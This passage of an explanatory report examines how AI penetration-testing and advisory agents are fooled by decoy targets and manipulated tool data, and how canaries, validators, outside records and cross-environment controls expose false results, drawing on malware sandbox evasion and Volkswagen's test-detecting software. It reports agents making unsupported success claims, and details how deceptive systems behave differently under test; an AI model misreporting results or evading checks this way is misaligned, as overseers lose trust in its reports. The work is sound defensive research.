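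XBOW used its validators to search copies of publicly available web applications for flaws, attacking each application 100 times for each type of flaw. It had reported 174 vulnerabilities by the time of the talk. Dolan-Gavitt promises "zero false positives" in the talk's title but gives no measured false-positive rate and describes some exceptions. For example, some home storage devices let users read any file by design, so an agent that reads a protected-looking file on one hasn't found a flaw. The applications also weren't designed to fool the validators, so the results don't show how the validators would perform against a target that was.

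A hostile target could pass several of these checks. A decoy that recognises a request for a five-second pause can wait five seconds before it responds. The agent cannot influence the validator's clock, but the target controls when it responds.

### What a canary rules out

XBOW's most robust validators look for a canary, a hard-to-guess string planted where only a real break-in could reach it. Before the test, a program puts the string in a file on the server, in the application's database, or on an internal web server closed to outsiders. A person can also plant one by hand, for example in a user's private profile, to test whether one user can read another's data. The validator's code compares the string the agent submits with the original and accepts the finding if they match.

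Dolan-Gavitt suggests a UUID, a standard format for long identifiers. The common random version has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so an agent that guessed a billion times a second for a year would have less than one chance in 10²⁰ of finding the right one. An agent that invents a plausible string fails for the same reason, and an agent that reads a file on its own machine by mistake will not find the canary there. If the target does not fake success, the probability of seeing the canary without a break-in is practically zero, so the likelihood ratio is enormous.

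A target's owner who knows the canary string and wants to deceive the tester can put it in a decoy database and return it to anyone whose request looks like an attack. If the decoy returns the canary as often as a genuine flaw would, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the canary adds no evidence. A longer string would not help, because the owner already knows it.

How much a canary proves against a decoy therefore depends on who knows it. Roh and colleagues used an isolated copy of a live system. If a tester planted a canary on the live system without telling the people who run the copy, an agent sent to the copy would return the copy's fake secret, and the validator would reject the agent's claim. But if those people later refreshed the copy from a backup of the live system, the copy would contain the canary too. The manager who orders a test usually wants honest results, but the staff who run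 the decoys may be able to read the canary.

Most agents that face a hostile target can't use a canary. A criminal can't plant one in a victim's database before breaking in, and a shopping agent can't plant one in a shop's order records. Planting one normally requires the cooperation of the target's owner, so the check is easiest to use where deliberate deception is least likely.

A canary can help confirm a claimed success, but a missing canary does not prove that an attack failed. The proxy that Chen and colleagues used could have removed a canary from a response just as it removed the login token.

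### Scoring an agent against known flaws

Validators test individual claims. To estimate what share of an agent's claims are real, a developer can run the agent on systems whose flaws are already known. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for this that scores the agent's reported findings, not how it reached them.

1. Experts write a list of the flaws known to exist in the target.
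2. A language model compares each finding with every flaw on the list and marks all plausible matches.
3. A matching algorithm pairs findings with flaws so that each flaw earns credit at most once, while crediting as many pairs as possible.
4. Experts periodically review findings that match nothing. If they confirm a new flaw, they add it to the list and rescore the earlier results.

Suppose a site has one flaw in its login page and one in its search page. An agent reports three findings, two that describe the login flaw and one so vague that it could mean either. The algorithm matches one of the first two to the login flaw and the vague one to the search flaw, then counts the remaining finding as a duplicate, so the agent has two correct findings instead of three. Under this protocol, a vague report can count as correct even when it is unclear which flaw it describes.

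Conde and colleagues use this count to calculate precision (also called positive predictive value). A finding based on a decoy should match nothing on the list, so it lowers the agent's precision. Experts reviewing the finding need evidence besides the decoy's own responses, or they could add an invented flaw to the list.

The language model in the second step compares descriptions without testing the evidence behind them, so the protocol would probably credit a report like Qwen3.7-Max's unsupported finding in ATOBench.

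If the agent will encounter decoys later, a developer also needs to include decoys among the test systems, or the measured precision will be too high. Even when measured on realistic targets, precision describes the agent's past reports and can't confirm a particular claim about a new system.

### Who controls what the check reads?

The table orders five kinds of check by how much more a deceptive target must do to pass each one after fooling the agent. The order is based on who controls the evidence, because no experiment has compared all five.

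| Check | Errors by the agent that it can catch | What a deceptive target still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rereads its own record | Some misreadings | Nothing |
| A second model reads the same record | More misreadings, and claims with no support in the record | Usually nothing |
| Code tests a new response from the target | Most inventions | Foresee the test and forge a response that passes |
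| Code looks for a canary | Nearly all inventions | Learn the string |
| Someone consults a record that a third party keeps | Nearly all inventions | Cause a real entry in the record, or control its keeper |

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) supports part of this order. It tested defences against contaminated content from an agent's tools. Self-reflection did worst, isolating the content from the rest of the model's context did better, and external validation did best.

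Experiments on financial advice show why rereading fails. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed real advisory conversations with ten customers, each lasting 23 turns. In every turn, an agent looked up risk scores and news for ten stocks and recommended three to five of them. Each conversation ran once with correct data and once with manipulated data. The manipulation reversed the risk scores, so that a speculative stock such as Tesla appeared to be among the safest, and added false headlines to match.

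The usual quality score for stock recommendations, which measures how well they match an expert ranking, hardly changed when the data was manipulated. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.744 to 0.723. An operator who used this score to judge success would think the agent was doing well, even though it was recommending stocks that were too risky for the customer. Across seven models, the share of turns with at least one unsuitable stock was 46% to 78% with correct data and 65% to 93% with manipulated data. The manipulation caused only part of the problem. The share was already high with correct data, partly because the agents had only ten stocks to choose from.

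*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of this work for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, extended the test to eight models. It found that asking an agent to verify its own recommendation did not work, because the agent checked it against the same manipulated data. About 80% of the risk scores that agents cited were exact copies of the false ones.

A second model with the same record would probably not have done much better. In the seven-model version, no agent explicitly questioned the reliability of the data in any of 1,563 manipulated turns. The seven models came from several companies, so the problem was not limited to one company's models. But their task was to give advice, and a model told to look for tampering might have found more.

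Code can sometimes detect a forgery from contradictions within the data. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested data-analysis agents whose tools returned altered results. On 118 tasks, success fell from 92–99% with correct results to 59–67% with altered ones, depending on the software that ran the agent. Recalculating a total can expose an altered number, but not swapped labels. If a report switches the labels on the northern and southern regions' sales, the total is still correct.

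A record kept elsewhere is harder to forge, and it shows whether the task succeeded when the goal is to change that record. If an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund has gone to their card, the customer's bank statement will eventually show whether it arrived. For a purchase, the statement shows only that the money left the account. The buyer would need the courier's records, and finally the parcel, to know whether the shop sent anything. The courier also has to be independent of the shop, since some scam sites come with a fake parcel-tracking page.

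A tester can also create an outside record by running a server and trying to make the target contact it. The attackers in Anthropic's account used this method to confirm that their exploits worked. The target can't edit the server's log, but a decoy can contact the server too, unless the decoy's owner blocks outgoing connections. An entry in the log therefore shows that a machine responded to the agent's message, but it may not be the machine the tester wanted to reach.

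An outside record can expose only the falsehoods it covers. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues tested a monitor that compared each displayed risk score with the correct one and raised an alarm if they differed by more than one point. It detected the full manipulation every time. But when the false scores were off by one point or less, it never raised an alarm, and the recommendations still changed 61% as much as under the full manipulation. False headlines, which a monitor of risk scores can't detect, also changed the recommendations on their own.

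*Sell Me This Stock* concludes that safe use requires checking recommendations against a data source that the agent can't influence. The agents in these experiments did not alter the data themselves, so when there is an opponent, the source must also be one that the opponent can't influence.

### Detecting a false result and acting on it

A check can detect a false result without preventing harm. In one of the finance experiments, *Sell Me This Stock* used a model's knowledge from training to cross-check the tool's data. The check flagged manipulated data in 99% to 100% of turns, but the agent's recommendations were no more suitable than before.

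Two probabilities determine how many false successes a check prevents:

share prevented = P(check flags the result | result is false) × P(agent drops the claim | check flags it)

In the finance experiment, the first probability was close to 1 and the second was effectively 0, so a better detector would not have helped. The warned version of Rouxii was in between. It recognised 97% of the honeypots but still listed 58% of those as vulnerable. If we treat that list as its claims, it recognised and left out only about 41% of the honeypots (0.97 × 0.42).

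Detection was probably easier in the finance experiment than it would be elsewhere, because the stocks belonged to well-known companies. A model can learn from its training that Tesla is a riskier investment than Procter & Gamble, but not whether a particular session token on a company's private site is genuine.

Agents often fail to use knowledge that could expose a false result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measured how often agents adopted corrupted results on questions that the same model answered correctly without the tool. For one type of corruption, they did so 56% of the time with a search tool, 34% with a code-execution tool and 27% with another agent acting as the tool. The agents may not have noticed anything wrong, so these figures don't show that they ignored warnings.

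Gemma 3, one of the models in the finance experiments, showed a similar gap. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues found that its internal activity differed between reversed and randomly shuffled risk scores, so the model carried some information about the manipulation that did not affect its advice. In the later version, directly changing such activity recovered less than 6% of the lost safety.

One remedy is to have separate code decide whether to accept the agent's result. XBOW's code rejects any finding that fails validation, and the agent can't overrule it. Similarly, a financial service could use a program that blocks any stock whose independently recorded risk exceeds the customer's limit. This could prevent an unsuitable recommendation even if the agent still relied on false data, although the agent would need correct data to find a good alternative.

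A gate like this also blocks real successes that the validator can't confirm. Dolan-Gavitt says that some flaws are inherently hard to validate automatically, such as those that let one user open another's records or misuse the rules of a business process. The code should therefore mark unconfirmed findings as doubtful, as with suspected decoys, instead of deleting them.

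## Does comparing results across environments expose a fake?

A validator tests the evidence for one result. A tester can also change the conditions of an attack and see whether the result changes. An attack that works because of a flaw should succeed where the flaw is present and fail where it is absent. If a target reports success for another reason, such as rewarding anything that looks like an attack, it may also report success where there is no flaw.

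An agent that compares results judges a pattern of responses instead of a single one. Even if a decoy returns a session token as often as a vulnerable page does, it may be much less likely to give the right responses to several related requests.

### Four comparisons

The simplest comparison is a negative control, a test on the same target in which the agent's attempt should fail. The agent could submit a made-up email address and password to the decoy login page that issued a worthless token. A genuine page would almost certainly reject them, but a decoy that accepts any login would issue another token.

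A control is more informative the more closely it resembles the attack. For SQL injection, the tester could also send a fragment of database code that looks much like the attack but would not let anyone in. A decoy that only checks for suspicious characters would accept both. To pass, a decoy has to distinguish the fragment that would work on a real site from the one that would not.

Negative controls are also useful outside security testing. A shopping agent that doubts a parcel-tracking page can enter an invented tracking number. If the page shows a parcel on its way, the agent has no reason to trust the page's result for the real number.

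The tester can also run the attack on two reference environments, one copy of the system known to contain the flaw and one known to be repaired. The results show whether the attack is a fair test. One of the invalid exploits that Gezgin and colleagues found only created a file through a project's normal functions. It would probably have created the same file on a repaired copy, which would have exposed the mistake. To pass this comparison, a decoy has to respond as the vulnerable copy does, including in details such as error messages.

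An agent can also repeat the test from a different account, session or network. A decoy passes this test if it deceives every visitor in the same way or recognises a returning tester. The router that Roh and colleagues built decides separately for each visitor whether to send them to the real application or to an isolated copy with its own storage. If the client allows it, an agent could leave a harmless record in the system it has broken into, and a colleague could look for the record from another network. If the agent was on the isolated copy, the record would be missing from the real application. The colleague would have to behave like an ordinary customer, because opening a fake page could send them to the copy too.

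In ATOBench, Chen and colleagues altered the response when customer A read customer B's basket, but not when B read A's. An agent with access to both accounts could have swapped them and received the true response, which might have been enough to expose the fake.

Finally, the tester can check the same fact in a second place. An agent that extracts a customer's address through a search page might compare it with the address on the customer's own account page. To pass this check, a decoy has to control both pages and keep them consistent. The strongest check usually uses a third party's record, because the target doesn't write it.

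Checking a result by a second route helps only if that check tests the fact in doubt. In the ATOBench token case, the proxy removed a scrambled password from the login token, but the altered token still worked on all four protected requests that Chen and colleagues tried. An agent that checked only whether the token worked would have missed the change.

Several comparisons also count as separate evidence only if the opponent could not have faked them all together. Everitt and colleagues' majority vote depends on this condition.

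### One flaw, two copies and a target

Suppose a client's shop runs widely available software, and one version of it has a published flaw. The tester installs that version and the repaired one, then writes a test that exploits the flaw and a harmless control that resembles the test. The tester runs both the test and the control on each installed copy and on the target.

| System | Test | Harmless control | What the tester can conclude |
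|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable copy | Success | Failure | The test can detect the flaw |
| Repaired copy | Failure | Failure | The test does not succeed without the flaw |
| Target with the real flaw | Success | Failure | The target matches the vulnerable copy |
| Decoy that accepts everything | Success | Success | The target matches neither copy, so the success is suspect |
| Decoy that imitates the flaw closely | Success | Failure | The target matches the vulnerable copy, so the decoy passes |

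The tester needs both copies because a failure on the target is informative only if the test succeeds on the vulnerable copy, and a success on the target is informative only if the test fails on the repaired copy.

Comparing results across environments exposes a decoy that accepts everything, but a close imitation of a real flaw produces the same pattern of results as the flaw itself. Suppose a third of an agent's claimed successes are real, a third come from decoys that accept everything, and a third come from close imitations. The comparison removes the second group, which raises the share of real successes from 33% to 50%. Repeating the comparison would not raise it further.

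If both trials fail on the target, the tester can't tell a repaired system from one that conceals the attack's success. But the client may have told the tester that the target runs the vulnerable version. In that case, a test that works on the copy and fails on the target is a reason to investigate. Juice Shop is free to download, so an agent in ATOBench's database case could in principle have noticed such a mismatch by running its own copy.

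### How much do more challenges help?

An imperfect decoy may pass one comparison by luck, so a tester can set several challenges. If a decoy gives the right response to each challenge 70% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of passing eight challenges is 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

A real system may also fail a challenge, for example because a request times out. If it gives the expected response 98% of the time, it has about an 85% chance of passing all eight challenges, so a tester who demands a perfect score would reject about one real flaw in seven. If the tester allows one failure, real flaws pass about 99% of the time, but the decoy's chance of passing rises from 6% to 26%.

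The 6% is too low when a single emulator, a program that imitates the real system, produces all eight responses, because an emulator that handles one challenge well will probably handle similar ones well too. Suppose half of all decoys use an emulator that is right 95% of the time, and the other half use one that is right 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but a decoy picked at random now passes all eight challenges about 33% of the time. In the extreme case, 70% of decoys get everything right and the rest get everything wrong, so eight challenges expose no more decoys than one would. Roh and colleagues' isolated copy is close to a decoy that gets everything right.

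### Malware that behaves well under observation

Malware analysts have compared results across environments for more than 15 years. They often run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated test system that records what the program does. Some malware looks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them, so the analyst may wrongly conclude that the program is safe.

Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware*, ran programs on two systems and compared their system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. They made six versions of a real malicious program from its source code, each using a different method to detect whether it was running on one particular system of the two. All six quit early on that system, and the comparison exposed them all.

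But when Balzarotti and colleagues tested ten malicious programs known not to look for a sandbox, five still behaved differently on the two systems, even though the Windows installations were identical. This can happen when a program reads the clock, for instance, or gets a different response from a remote server.

To remove these differences, Balzarotti and colleagues recorded what each program read during its first run, including file contents, the time and network responses, and gave it the same inputs during the second run. All ten programs then behaved the same way on both systems. In a separate test, the method flagged all ten programs protected by tools that detect the sandbox or malfunction in it.

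Neither system was an ordinary computer, so malware that recognised both could have escaped detection. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) therefore used an ordinary computer with no monitoring software inside it as the reference. The researchers recorded its network traffic from outside and compared its disk before and after each run. They ran 110,005 samples on this computer and in three kinds of sandbox, and flagged 5,835 as evasive.

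Of the flagged samples, 2,530 made lasting changes on the ordinary computer but made none in any of the three sandboxes. Comparing lasting changes across the sandboxes alone would have missed these samples, because all three sandboxes agreed. Adding another environment helps little if the opponent can recognise it as easily as the others.

Kirat and colleagues had no independent record of which of the 110,005 samples were evasive. They set their detection threshold on a smaller collection, in which they had classified 111 samples as evasive and 119 as not. At that threshold, every sample they flagged in the smaller collection was evasive, but they caught only 40% of the evasive ones. Because they chose the threshold using these same samples, its precision may have been lower on the larger set.

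### Diesel cars that passed only in the laboratory

Comparison also exposed a faked result in the car industry. American regulators limit a car's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants. In the official test, the car follows a fixed driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on public roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hilly roads. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. When the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested these two on the official cycle in its laboratory, one emitted about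 half the permitted NOx and the other just over a third.

Roads differ from laboratories in many ways, but other evidence made several innocent explanations unlikely. Thompson and colleagues ran their portable instrument alongside the laboratory's equipment while the second car was tested over the official cycle, and the two NOx readings differed by less than 20%. A cold start raises emissions, but the official cycle included one and the road tests began with warm engines, so this difference should have made the road emissions lower.

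The equipment and passengers added about 300 kg to each of the two high-emitting cars, and the extra weight may have increased their emissions slightly. The third car carried more than 500 kg and still met the limit on most routes. It was a different model, so the comparison is imperfect, but its results showed that a diesel car could meet the limit under similar conditions.

A single road measurement could still have misled researchers by matching the laboratory results. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, the second car emitted about six times the permitted NOx on average, but it stayed within the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

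The road tests revealed a discrepancy but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation. The cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the affected cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving.

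### Have researchers tried this with AI agents?

There are more arguments for comparing results across environments than tests of whether it helps AI agents detect a fake. Chen and colleagues compared paired runs, one with true responses and one with altered responses, but they did this to measure the agents. Each agent saw only its own run, so it could not use the comparison to find the alteration.

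A few security tools make simple comparisons. For example, XBOW sends a pair of timed requests, and Xie and colleagues screen for honeypots before an attack. Their screening caught half of the honeypots and rejected no real machines, but it was tested in one small laboratory with decoys that did not adapt to the comparison.

ARTEX sometimes ran a control unprompted, which shows that an agent can make a useful comparison. It does not show how often an agent would do so or how many false reports this would prevent. None of these studies compared false reports from agents required to run controls with those from matched agents that were not.

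The malware and diesel cases are therefore the best evidence that the method can work against deliberate deception. But the analysts and regulators in those cases had the program or the car and could move it to another environment. An agent testing a remote server can't move the server, so it has to change its own requests, its accounts or the network it connects from.

### When honest systems disagree

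Two genuine systems can give different results. They may run different versions of the software or serve different content in different regions. A site may also limit how many requests a visitor can send, so a repeated attack can fail even though the flaw is still there.

Kirat and colleagues list evasion as only one of four reasons why malware may behave differently across systems. The others are random choices in the program, differences in the installed software, and differences in outside services. To reduce these effects, they ran each sample on all systems at the same time, installed the same basic software, and gave identical responses to some network requests.

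Kirat and colleagues also ran a negative control, a program that did nothing except wait, on every system. They treated any changes during its run as the operating system's normal activity and removed them from the malware results. A tester could similarly record how a target responds to ordinary requests before sending an attack.

The comparison also has to ignore harmless differences. A genuine site issues a new session token at every login, so two different tokens do not suggest a fake. Kirat and colleagues compared behaviour at several levels, so two runs that created files with different random names still counted as similar. On their labelled samples, a simpler comparison of the lists of changes did not exceed 89% precision at any threshold.

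If real successes often produce mismatches too, a mismatch is weak evidence of a fake. Suppose that one claimed success in ten is fake and that every fake produces a mismatch. If half of the real successes also produce one, only 18% of mismatches come from fakes. If better controls reduce the rate among real successes to 5%, the share rises to 69%. One half was the rate in Balzarotti and colleagues' plain reruns, though web applications could differ more or less often than those ten programs.

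Chance is easier to handle. A tester can send the attack five times and the control five times in random order. If all five attacks succeed and all five controls fail, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the type of request made no difference, the five successes would all fall on the attacks in only one of 252 possible arrangements. With one attack and one control, a single success would fall on the attack half the time.

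This calculation shows that the target responds differently to the attack and the control, but a decoy can do that too. It also assumes that one request does not affect the next, which may be false if the site blocks repeated attempts. A script should send the requests, because an agent that repeats the attack from the beginning may make different choices each time.

Even a carefully chosen reference may not represent other systems. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023), a talk based on data from 5.6 million computers, describes malware whose behaviour changes between computers and over time. A single reference run can therefore differ from the next real run even if neither involves an analyst.

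### Missing copies and extra cost

Reference copies are easiest to obtain for published flaws in widely available software, because the tester can install both the flawed version and the repaired one. A company's own application may have no public copy. If the flaw is new, no repair exists yet, but a tester with the source code could change the suspected line and see whether the attack stops working.

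A copy can also be misleading if it lacks the data, settings or connected services of the real system. For example, an attack might fail on a client's test version of the application because that version is newer or can't reach the production database. The tester needs to know about these differences before treating a mismatch as evidence of deception.

Agents outside security testing usually have no honest copy of their target to compare against. A shopping agent can't install an honest version of a shop and place the same order there. It can still test the shop with an invented tracking number or look for an independent record, but neither check is certain to reveal whether the shop will send the goods.

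Comparisons also take time and money. Testing one flaw with five attacks and five controls on each of the three systems in the worked example takes 30 runs. However, the tester only has to do the 20 runs on the copies once, and can limit the comparison to claimed successes. In the earlier example with 1,000 probes and 19 claims, ten trials per claim would add 190 requests to the target, which could slow the site down or alert its defenders.

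Comparing results from two systems that malware could recognise can be much faster than using one system designed to be hard for malware to detect. In one example from Balzarotti and colleagues, a task took about 4 seconds in their sandbox and less than 2 seconds on the reference system, but 77 seconds in the hard-to-detect system.

Comparisons in the physical world can cost much more. Slides about the diesel project by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) list a proposed budget of about $194,000, including several options, and an award of about $69,000. The project covered three cars. A test on that scale makes sense for a car model that sells in large numbers, but not for a single doubtful purchase.

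### A target that recognises the comparison

A target can defeat a comparison if it can detect the trials and return the expected result for each one. Volkswagen's software did this in the laboratory. According to the regulators' notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Repeating the official test would only have produced more good results.

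A security tool that always sends the same control would have the same weakness, because a defender who studies the tool can make the decoy reject that control and accept the attack. Testers can make this harder by choosing controls at random for each test and mixing them with ordinary requests. After the discovery at Volkswagen, CARB told carmakers that it would begin using enhanced procedures to test diesel cars, and it planned to look for similar software in other manufacturers' vehicles.

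Attempts to make environments identical can also reveal the comparison to the target. Kirat and colleagues directed requests for nonexistent internet addresses to a simulated network, so that malware would show more of its behaviour. They point out that malware could look up an address known not to exist. This lookup would serve as a negative control, since a response would mean the malware is probably in a test system.

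A target may also pass without recognising any particular trial, by answering everything consistently. For example, AgentSnare uses a ledger to repeat the same false fact whichever command the tester uses, so checking that fact with a second command inside the decoy adds little evidence.

The isolated copy is even harder to expose, because it should respond to the attack and the control just as a vulnerable reference copy would. More trials from the same connection will not reveal it. The tester has to compare something the copy does not share with the live system, such as the record left for a colleague to find. This comparison also fails if the router identifies the colleague as part of the same test.
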